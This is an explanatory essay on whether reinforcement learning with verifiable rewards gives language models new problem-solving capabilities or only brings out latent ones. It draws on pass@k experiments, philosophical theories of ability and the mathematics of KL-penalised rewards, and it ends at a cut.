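# What counts as a new capability and what counts as eliciting a latent one in language models

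## The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly mathematics and code. It drove much of the progress behind "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025). Researchers agree that models score far better after RLVR, but disagree about what the better scores mean. Some think RLVR can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, while others think it only makes the model produce more often what it could already produce. The disagreement is partly about experiments and in large part about what "new" and "capability" mean.

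### How training changes the probability of an answer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Sampling software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Repeating this produces a trajectory: one complete answer, reasoning steps included. The probability of a trajectory $y$ for a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

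$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, but has not yet been trained further for tasks or behaviour. Given a competition problem, it spreads its probability over an enormous number of trajectories, including correct solutions, solutions with a mistake, and partial solutions that drift into a different exercise. The model's success rate on that problem, $p$, is the total probability of all the trajectories that end in the correct answer.

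RLVR changes $p$ in rounds. In the common recipe, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model first samples a group of answers to one problem, say eight. A verifier, here a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, gives each trajectory a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then scores each trajectory against its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

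Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters so that trajectories with a positive score (the "advantage") become more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training uses no worked solutions, and the model learns only from text it generated itself.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-advantage groups and points out that the problems a model most needs to learn from give the algorithm no signal. At $p = 0.0001$, only about one group of eight in 1,250 contains a correct answer. This suggests that RLVR can only amplify existing successes, but does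 not quite prove it, because all problems share the same parameters. Training on problems the model sometimes solves therefore also shifts its probabilities on problems it never solves. Whether that shift is ever large enough to matter is an empirical question.

### Pass@k

The usual instrument for studying this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. For one problem with success rate $p$ and independent samples, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

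$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.0001$ as before, the same model succeeds about 0.01% of the time at $k = 1$, 2.5% at $k = 256$, and 63% at $k = 10{,}000$.

Since $p$ is unknown in practice, evaluators draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, estimate pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, and average over a benchmark. Because of this averaging, two models can change places as $k$ grows. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, so it scores 50% at every $k$. A second model solves every problem one time in ten. It scores 10% at $k = 1$, overtakes the first model at $k = 7$ with 52%, and reaches 99.9% at $k = 64$.

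### The experiment that set off the dispute

In April 2025 a group at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported this kind of crossing in real models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, later revised) took models that other teams had trained with RLVR and compared each with the model it started from.

The mathematics experiments started from base models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter version specialised for maths, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K (school word problems) to AIME24 (30 problems from a 2024 American competition). Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The largest $k$ was 128 on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24 and another competition set, AMC23.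 The experiments on code and on mathematics with images started from models that already had some post-training (any training after pretraining), because RLVR on pure base models tends to be unstable for those tasks.

The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$. The base models improved faster as $k$ rose, and Yue and colleagues report that they overtook the trained models somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. With the 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva benchmark, the base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same on code and visual problems.

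They also trained a model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH set and measured it during training. Scores are percentages, and the held-out problems are 821 others from the same set.

| Model | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-out | pass@256, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen2.5-7B) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
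| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After training with GRPO, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on held-out problems nearly tripled, while the share of problems solvable in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by 5 points. Replacing GRPO with any of five other algorithms made little difference, and in every case the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 on the held-out set.

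The project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* says that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions at large $k$ "without exception". In the paper's results at $k = 256$, however, a model trained with Reinforce++, one of the alternative algorithms, still scores slightly higher than the base model on the held-out problems (69.7 against 69.1) and on two other sets. The held-out gap is about five problems, and the curves may well cross at larger $k$. Still, it is safer to say that RLVR fails to raise large-$k$ performance in these runs than that it lowers it. Performance declines clearly with longer training.

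#### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k is weak evidence of reasoning ability if the correct answers are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guesser has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME24, after easily guessed problems were filtered out, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one ambiguous case) and 4 of 6 for the trained one.

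These are small samples, and whether reasoning counts as correct is a judgement call. The paper prints two base-model solutions from AIME24 as examples of correct chains. In the first, a counting problem about the residents of a town, the model sums four group sizes and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model reaches the right answer by a sound method despite faulty arithmetic. The code results are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by luck.

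#### Coverage and perplexity

If RLVR taught models to solve new problems, there should be problems that only the trained model solves. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a stretch of about fifty coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve. That one could easily be sampling noise. But such cases would be the evidence that RLVR teaches models to solve new problems, and fifty problems are too few to show how often they occur.

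The last test measures the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the base model assigns high probability to the tokens on average.

For an answer of $T$ tokens this works out as

$$\text{PPL} = \pi(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer.

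Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers from each model for two AIME24 problems and used the base model to score how predictable each answer was. The trained model's answers fell in the more predictable part of the range of the base model's own answers. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution.

This is the weakest part of the case. It rests on only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the step that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token solution is routine except for one token, which carries the key idea and to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token adds about 0.014 to the average negative log-probability and raises the perplexity by 1.4%, too little to notice on a plot, even though it makes the whole solution a million times less likely.

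#### The comparison with distillation

Yue and colleagues tested whether another kind of training could raise pass@k at large $k$, since RLVR's failure to raise it would mean little if no training could. They used a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Distillation is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers; here the examples were long solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at both small and large $k$. Pass@k can therefore reveal an expansion in what a model can solve, and in these experiments it showed one for distillation but not for RLVR.

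Yue and colleagues explain this by describing pretraining as a prior. The space of possible answers is so vast that a model could never find a reward by chance without pretraining to guide it, but that guidance also keeps its samples close to what pretraining made likely. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference, where the paper was runner-up for best paper, they contrasted this with AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a famous game was a strategy it had found on its own. They doubt that open RLVR work has yet led a language model to a comparable discovery.

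### Two views of what happened

The sharpening view is the claim that reinforcement learning only makes more likely what the base model could already produce. Its proponents state it with varying strength. Yang Yue, who led the study *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, wrote that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) "doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve", as quoted by the news site The Decoder. On the study's project page, the team declines to claim that RL cannot go beyond the base model, and allows that larger models and more data could change the outcome. Much of the dispute has been over Yue's general statement about RLVR rather than the narrower account of what the experiments found.

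Later work supports the narrower version. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right after it, judging the earlier model by its single most-favoured answer. When sampled 64 times, the model before RL solved all 29. But it already averaged a 23.5% success rate per attempt on these problems, so the result is little evidence about hard ones. The paper concludes that short RL mostly brings out latent capability (capability that ordinary behaviour does not show), while longer RL can add "modest genuine reasoning improvements".

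Cai and colleagues found that plain RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five starting models. They then added a little SFT on a teacher's solutions to about twenty problems at the edge of the model's ability, followed it with RL, and repeated the cycle three times. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the starting models. They count this as reinforcement learning moving the capability boundary. A defender of the sharpening view would credit the teacher, and the distillation result lends some support to that reply.

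The expansion view is that reinforcement learning can give a model capabilities the base model lacked. Some of its proponents accept pass@k as the test but report different results. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* revisits the pass@k experiments and finds that RLVR can extend the reasoning boundary. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) say that prolonged training uncovers strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling", including on tasks where the base model fails at every number of attempts they tried (ProRL abstract, in the reading list *Awesome RLVR Reasoning Boundary*).

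Others use "improvement" in its everyday sense, which does not require testing at large $k$. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles as "substantial reasoning improvements". In this sense, a model reasons better if it gets more problems right, regardless of how often the earlier model would have solved them in 256 tries.

Both sides can accept every figure in the table above, so taking more samples to make the figures more precise would not settle their disagreement. People who hold the sharpening view point to the right-hand column, where the base model could reach 69.1% of the held-out problems and the trained model 63.9%. They conclude that training added nothing to what the model can do and took a little away. People who locate capability in what a model does when asked point to the pass@1 column. They argue that a model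 that answers 28.3% of olympiad problems on the first try can do something that a model at 10.2% cannot. To them, the 69.1% describes a search procedure that needs an answer key to pick out the correct answers.

The number of samples does matter in the dispute over problems that the starting model never solves. In its developers' tests, AceReason-Nemotron, an RL-trained model, solved four AIME24 problems that its starting model did not solve in 64 samples. The project page for Yue et al.'s *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that, with further sampling, the starting model solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. A problem that a model solves once in 5,120 attempts will look unsolvable in a 64-sample test almost 99% of the time. Taking more samples is legitimate, but there is no natural point at which to stop. The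 page concedes that random typing would eventually succeed, but argues that the size of the probability matters, because training might find a one-in-100,000 solution and will almost certainly never find a one-in-10-billion one. That reply is sensible, and it changes the claim from what a base model can do to what it can do in a limited number of attempts.

The pass@1 gains that the other side relies on may partly reflect better formatting. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, suspects that a large part of small-scale open RLVR work is to some extent about formatting, and notes that most of the studies use Qwen 2.5, the family where RLVR shows the largest gains on such tasks. A base model scores zero if it works out the right number but presents it in a form the verifier rejects. Teaching it to present the answer properly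 raises pass@1, but few people would count that as learning mathematics.

### The choices inside "new" and "capability"

Calling a result a new capability, or denying that it is one, takes a position on several separate questions. Yue's experiment answers most of them by its design:

- How many attempts still count as within reach? A problem with $p = 0.0001$ usually looks impossible at $k = 256$ and usually falls at $k = 10{,}000$.
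- Is a rare success an ability at all? If it is, then making it dependable is an improvement in something the model had. If it isn't, the dependable version may be the first time the model has had it.
- A model may be able to carry out a method and seldom use it where it applies. Someone has to decide whether learning the right occasion adds a capability.
- How large an intervention can bring something out before the intervention deserves the credit? A better prompt, 450 training steps and sixty solutions from a teacher are very different amounts of help.
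- Whether combining familiar skills in an unfamiliar way yields something new, or only a rearrangement.
- How finely to describe the thing in question. "Solves AIME24 problem 16", "counts by inclusion and exclusion" and "does competition mathematics" are all fair descriptions of the same output, and a model can gain the first while already having the second.
- Which model is the baseline? The mathematics experiments start from base models, but AceReason-Nemotron and *Scaling Up RL* start from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had already learned from a stronger system's solutions.
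- Where does the model end and its equipment begin? Pass@1,024 credits the base model with a success even when 1,023 of its answers are wrong and only someone holding the answer key could pick out the right one.

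## What it means to say that a model can do something

Philosophers have long argued about how to define ability, mostly because debates about free will involve whether someone was able to act differently than they did. Their definitions differ over abilities that nobody is exercising, which are the kind at issue with RLVR. When a base model fails at a competition problem and the same model solves it after RLVR, people want to know whether the base model could have solved it all along.

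Language models don't fit neatly into the philosophical literature on abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) attributes abilities only to agents, and dispositions such as fragility to mere objects. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, leave open whether a model is an agent and note that people already talk about what enzymes and particle detectors are able to do. That seems good enough here, since evaluators need some rule for deciding when "it can do this" is true whether or not a model is an agent.

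### The conditional analysis

On the most prominent proposal, the conditional analysis, S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to. The version that later writers attack goes back to G. E. Moore. The analysis explains how someone can have an ability without using it. For example, a person sitting still is able to stand because she would stand if she tried.

Keith Lehrer produced the best-known counterexample in 1968. He imagined that someone offers him a bowl of small, round red candies, and that he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it, so the conditional is true. But he is unable to take one because he cannot bring himself to choose to. Satisfying the conditional is therefore not enough to have the ability.

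The opposite problem arises when a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have holed the putt if she had tried, yet one miss hardly shows that she lacked the ability. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) gives a more everyday example, in which you try to pick up a coin and it slips.

The golfer's problem is acute for language models because their outputs are sampled randomly. A trained model that solves a problem in six samples out of ten fails in the other four, so if "can" strictly means "would succeed", the model lacks the ability even after training. A usable definition has to be "would succeed often enough", which requires choosing a success rate.

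### Finks, masks and the new dispositionalism

The same difficulties arise for things with no will. An object can be disposed to break when struck even if it would not break if struck, and it can lack that disposition even if it would break. Suppose a live wire has a safety device that cuts the power as soon as anyone touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it would not conduct if touched. The device is what philosophers call a fink, which removes a disposition at the moment of testing. A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as packing does for a fragile glass. Conversely, a dead wire with a device that switches it on at a touch would conduct if touched, although it has no disposition to conduct while it is dead. Vetter and Jaster also describe a concrete block rigged to explode when struck, which mimics fragility.

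Michael Fara, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Smith argue that since simple conditionals fail for dispositions in general, their failure for abilities is unsurprising, and abilities may still be a kind of disposition. This view is called the new dispositionalism. For Fara, an agent is able to do something in given circumstances exactly when she is disposed to do it, in those circumstances, if she tries. Vihvelin's definition, which Vetter sets out in full in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, is more demanding about the basis of the ability. It requires the agent to have some intrinsic property such that, if she tried and kept that property for long enough, her trying and the property would together cause the action. Smith and Vihvelin give conditionals a larger role than Fara does.

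The golfer has a masked ability because, in Vetter's version, a gust of wind carries the ball away. Lehrer's candy case is like the dead wire, since the person lacks the ability but would gain it on trying. Masks can also be internal. On Vetter and Jaster's account, someone too drunk to do a handstand keeps the ability, because the drink interferes from outside the particular mechanism that produces handstands. Language models can have both kinds of mask. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a content filter that stops every harmful answer from reaching the user. The model keeps its general ability to write such answers, and the filter masks it from outside. A badly chosen prompt can do the same, while a tendency learned in training could mask an ability from inside.

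The problem raised by the candy case remains. Suppose Betty is in a coma. If she tried to raise her arm, she would no longer be in a coma, so she would succeed. Fara denies that she is disposed to raise her arm upon trying, because nothing is disposed to respond to a condition it cannot be in. By the same reasoning, a rubber ball nailed to a wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke objects that this makes a ball's bounciness depend on a nail. Vihvelin answers that in one sense Betty can raise her arm and merely cannot try, while in another sense she cannot raise it, because she lacks further dispositions, such as forming intentions for reasons. Vetter and Jaster reply that a coma might leave the mechanisms for all of this intact and only deprive them of input. Betty still could not add 279 and 315 in her head, in a perfectly good sense of "could". They conclude that ability,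 in one important sense, requires being able to start the action, so a working mechanism is not enough.

Clarke has a broader objection to the new dispositionalism. Suppose something would stop me if I tried to act, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me. I may still have the general capacity to act, but whether I exercise it isn't up to me, and in an ordinary sense I am unable to act. If this objection is right, the new dispositionalists have explained a real capacity but not ability.

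### General and specific ability

The standard reply to Clarke is that there are two kinds of ability. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racket has both the general and the specific ability to serve, but miles from any court has only the general one. The new dispositionalists can say that they were defining general ability, which a player still has without a racket and which someone facing Clarke's obstacle might still have.

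Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, argues that calling an ability "general" conflates two independent questions, namely whether someone can have the ability without a present opportunity to use it, and how wide a range of circumstances it covers. He imagines four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while music is playing. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. In silence, all four keep their abilities but lack the opportunity to use them, so the differences between their abilities must lie in the range of circumstances each one covers.

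A prompt can have the same role as the music. A base model that solves a problem only after one peculiar prompt is like Marvin, and a trained model that solves it however the user words the question is like Margot. In that case, training has widened the range of prompts with which the model can solve the problem, and neither "created" nor "uncovered" describes that change well.

Other philosophers treat ability as a restricted kind of possibility. On this modal analysis, S has the ability to A if and only if S does A in some possible situation that meets a condition C. In David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer's version, context determines C. If a thief has taken Jane's bicycle, "Jane can ride a bicycle" is true in a conversation about her skills but false in one about how she will get home. Both sides of the RLVR dispute could likewise be right, because one side holds only the base model's weights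 fixed and allows many samples, while the other also holds fixed the ordinary prompt and the limit of one attempt.

Anthony Kenny objected that ability and possibility obey different logic. Given a pack of cards, he can pick out a card that is red or black on request, but he cannot pick out a red one on request, or a black one. If it is possible that one of two things happens, however, at least one of them is possible. Similarly, a model that guesses at an AIME problem can certainly produce one of the thousand possible answers, but it does not follow that it can produce the right one. Some defenders of the modal analysis respond by requiring success across a set of nearby situations, which again makes reliability part of ability.

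### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the behaviour that shows it or fails to. Harding and Sharadin take the distinction from Noam Chomsky, who drew it for language in 1965, and apply it more broadly. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he is distracted or the light is bad, he will make mistakes, but his competence is unchanged. A language model's performance also depends on conditions, including the prompt, the sampling method and the way software splits text into tokens. Changing any of these can raise scores without changing the model's weights.

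Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines in 2020. According to Harding and Sharadin, his point was that the same test conditions can constrain different subjects' performance differently, so treating subjects identically may not be fair. They extend this to comparisons between models and recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best. By that standard, Yue and colleagues' choice to give base and trained models the same prompt was debatable. If the shared prompt handicapped either model, it was probably the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. That would make the trained model's lead at a single attempt less impressive and the base model's lead at large $k$ more impressive.

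The distinction between competence and performance is easy to misuse, because anyone can attribute any failure to performance and claim a competence that never shows itself. The distinction establishes that a model's failure before RLVR does not prove inability, but establishing anything more requires a further criterion.

### "Whatever I ask, output 57"

Harding and Sharadin think that machine-learning researchers use a version of the modal analysis, on which a model can do X if and only if it reliably does X under some background conditions. This analysis handles masks well, because failure under one prompt doesn't show that the model can't do X if another prompt works.

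Harding and Sharadin reject the common view because a model can be right by coincidence. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. This example alone doesn't refute the common view, which demands reliability across questions, because the same instruction would give the wrong answer to almost every other sum. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from questions to inputs, so a strategy could work out each sum beforehand and write the result into the instruction, pairing 25 + 36 with "output 61". The model would then be right every time, and on the common view it could add, even though whoever wrote the prompts did the adding.

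A model's answers on a real evaluation may not show that it has the ability being tested. The early language model BERT scored well on tests of whether a set of premises entails a conclusion, but researchers traced much of its success to three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. GPT-4 answered questions about cause and effect, but it had largely memorised the dataset they came from.

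Under the conditional analysis of model abilities, a model can do X if there are background conditions in which, reliably across questions, it succeeds at X when its output is best explained as directed at X. "Trying" to do X means only that the output is best explained this way, so the model doesn't need a will.

An evaluator can test whether a model's output is an attempt at addition by changing the input. The answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question is reworded to ask for "the sum of" the same numbers, because the rewording does not affect the sum. If the model is instructed to output 57, its answer stays at 57 when the numbers change, so the output does not count as an attempt at addition. The evaluator asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the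 rest.

Leaving lucky hits aside, this splits a model's success rate into two factors:

$$p = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

Two base models can each solve a problem in 2% of samples for different reasons. One attempts it in only 4% of samples and succeeds in half of those attempts, while the other always attempts it but succeeds only 2% of the time. If RLVR raises both success rates to 50%, training need only have made the first model attempt the problem every time, but it has made the second model's attempts 25 times more likely to succeed. The two models have identical pass@k curves before training, so pass@k cannot show whether a model rarely attempts the problem or rarely succeeds when it does, which is the difference that matters on Harding and Sharadin's account.

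They use the distinction to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model based on people's preferences between answers. RLHF makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech, but light fine-tuning or a clever prompt brings the behaviour back. They infer that RLHF mostly changes how often the model tries, not how often it succeeds when it does try. Whether RLVR works the same way on mathematics is an open empirical question, and the analogy with RLHF is not evidence either way.

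#### Does the test for trying work?

Checking whether an answer stays the same under harmless rewording works well as a test of whether the model is attempting an addition problem. It works less well for hard problems, because a sampled model can give a different answer each time to the same question. If the model makes a different mistake in every failed attempt, the test classes real attempts that failed as non-attempts. When success is rare, even correct answers usually don't recur under rewording, so no attempts are left to judge. When success is moderately common, correct answers recur but scattered errors don't, so discarding the "non-attempts" overstates the model's ability. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but it also hides the rare successes that the RLVR dispute is about.

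An evaluator could instead read the reasoning and decide whether it addresses the problem, which is workable but a matter of judgement. Harding and Sharadin present their test as one option among others and expect that some cases will require looking inside the model. They also concede that the test cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour, and that for very specific capabilities every change to the input may be relevant. Solving one particular olympiad problem is close to being that specific, since changing a number often makes it a different problem, so the account works better for a family of problems than for a single one.

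### One failure with three possible explanations

If a base model solves a problem only after RLVR, whether training removed a mask or created an ability depends on why the model failed before. Its text may have drifted into other exercises, and a better prompt would have got it to work on the problem and solve it. Or the mechanism for a solution may have been intact, as in Betty's coma, but no prompt would have got the model to work on the problem. Or the model may have worked on the problem every time and gone wrong at the same step under every prompt.

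| Account | A better prompt would have worked | No prompt would have started it | It started and went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | Had the ability | Had the ability | Training created it |
| Fara's dispositions | Training removed a mask | Training created it | Training created it |
| Vihvelin's dispositions | Training removed a mask | Depends on the context | Training created it |
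| General ability, judged across prompts | Training widened its range | Training created it | Training created it |
| Competence and performance | Had the competence | Had the competence | Training created it |
| Common view in machine learning | Had the ability | Training created it | Training created it |
| Success when the model "tries" | Had the ability | Unclear | Training created it |

The accounts largely agree except in the middle column, where the conditional analysis gives the same wrong answer as in the candy example. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which RLHF is so thorough that no prompt would ever get a model to try to produce hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin offer a possible amendment from work on human ability, which requires that some action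 practically available to the model would lead to success. They suggest measuring availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing the action. The amended account would then depend on how likely the model is to make an attempt, which the original analysis was meant to set aside.

I think Vetter and Jaster's argument about Betty settles the middle column for practical purposes, since a solution that nothing can trigger is not something the model can do. Real results are less clear-cut than the table, because base models often start and finish a solution correctly on occasional attempts under the ordinary prompt. Whether such a model has the ability then depends on how much reliability an ability requires.

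### When training changes the thing itself

So far "the model" has meant a single thing that training changes. Harding and Sharadin instead identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so RLVR produces a second model. They see no difference in kind between tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from its weights. Strictly speaking, then, the base model gains no capabilities from RLVR, and the question is what we can infer about it from the second model's success.

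If a model solves a problem after training, it does not follow that the base model could already solve it. Fara allows that trying to do something can include putting oneself in circumstances that favour it, as when he does long division to fall asleep. Vetter replies that a person who cannot swim can take swimming lessons, and a deaf person can have an operation. At best, this shows that they could acquire the ability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is like the swimming lessons, so success after it shows at best that the base model could acquire the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept only that success after a small amount of fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

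The evidence is indirect because, on Vihvelin's definition, the intrinsic property behind an ability has to persist from the attempt to the action, and RLVR changes a model's intrinsic properties by design. But this doesn't make every gain new. Sobering up also changes what goes on inside a body, and the drunk acrobat could do handstands all along. Whether a gain is new depends on whether the part responsible for solving the problem was already there and survived training. A glass is easy to separate from its packing, but in a neural network the same parameters may help both to carry out a method and to determine whether the model starts on it, so there may be no clean line between the mechanism and what masks it.

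Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the weights unchanged. If a base model solves the problem under another prompt or sampling method, and the prompt doesn't give away the solution, then the model already had what it needed to succeed. The sampling experiments of Yue and colleagues are therefore more direct evidence about latent capability than any training result. A failed search shows much less, because an untried prompt might have worked. After a failed search, "training removed a mask" is a hypothesis about mechanism, and supporting it requires evidence from inside both models that the computation behind the trained model's solution was already present in the base model.

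## Outputs that are possible and outputs that are within reach

A base model gives every possible answer at least some probability, so its next sample could solve a problem no matter how many times it has failed. If "can produce" only means that this probability is above zero, every base model can already produce every answer, and training can't add any. Both sides of the RLVR dispute therefore need a stricter standard. Most proposals set a minimum probability, which depends on how many samples someone is willing to take.

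### Why no answer has probability zero

A language model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Since $e^{z_v}$ is positive for any finite score, every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite text. A model's support is the set of outputs with positive probability, so all models with the same vocabulary have the same support, including a model whose weights are still random.

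Harding and Sharadin imagine an extreme case, a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and draws every token uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it produces any particular 100-token answer with probability $50{,}000^{-100}$, or about $10^{-470}$. Drawing a trillion samples a second since the Big Bang would yield fewer than $10^{30}$ samples. UNIFORM has every proof and every program in its support, yet Harding and Sharadin think very few ability claims are true of it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, likewise call strict support "too weak" for analysing capability.

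An output can have a probability of exactly zero when sampling software discards unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. If a solution requires a token that ranks sixtieth at its position, top-k sampling with $k = 50$ will never produce that solution. But anyone with access to the weights can remove the zero by changing the sampling settings.

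Sampling settings may also affect what a model learns, since RLVR trains on sampled answers. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a coding experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model. In all three comparisons, runs that widened the set of allowed tokens during training ended with better estimated validation scores than matched runs that kept it at the ten most likely. The paper presents this result as preliminary, partly because the change also altered how heavily training weighted each sample.

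### What a penalised reward does to the probabilities

A piece of mathematics often comes up in support of the sharpening view. Many reinforcement learning recipes reward correct answers but subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a problem $x$, with $p_0$ the starting model and $R$ the reward, the aim is to find the distribution $q$ that maximises

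$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each $q(y \mid x)$ to zero:

$$R(x,y) - \beta\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + 1\right] - \lambda = 0$$

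Solving for $q$ gives

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_0(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best distribution is the old one with each answer reweighted according to its reward. The exponential is never zero, so $q$ has exactly the same support as $p_0$. This may look like a proof that RL cannot add anything, but the support already contains every text, so staying inside it rules nothing out.

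The formula allows enormous changes. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the odds of success are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts reaches a 50% success rate at $\beta \approx 0.11$. Even a starting model like UNIFORM would produce a single rewarded 100-token answer half the time at $\beta \approx 0.0009$. But the formula weighs every possible text, while a real algorithm learns only from the texts it samples. No training run could achieve the UNIFORM result, because it would first have to find the answer. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) makes this distinction for training on stored samples. Lowering $\beta$ can sharpen the weights on the answers already drawn, but it cannot change the chance that the starting model drew a useful one.

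Dividing the formula for one answer $a$ by the formula for another answer $b$ shows when a rare answer overtakes a common one:

$$\log \frac{q(a \mid x)}{q(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{p_0(a \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)} + \frac{R(x,a) - R(x,b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose a correct answer starts out 1,000 times less likely than a popular wrong one. It becomes the more likely of the two once $1/\beta$ exceeds $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. At $\beta = 0.2$ it is about seven times less likely, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is 22 times more likely. Li and Liu point out that this kind of crossing can make a new behaviour seem to appear suddenly, even though the model could already produce it.

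#### What the derivation leaves out

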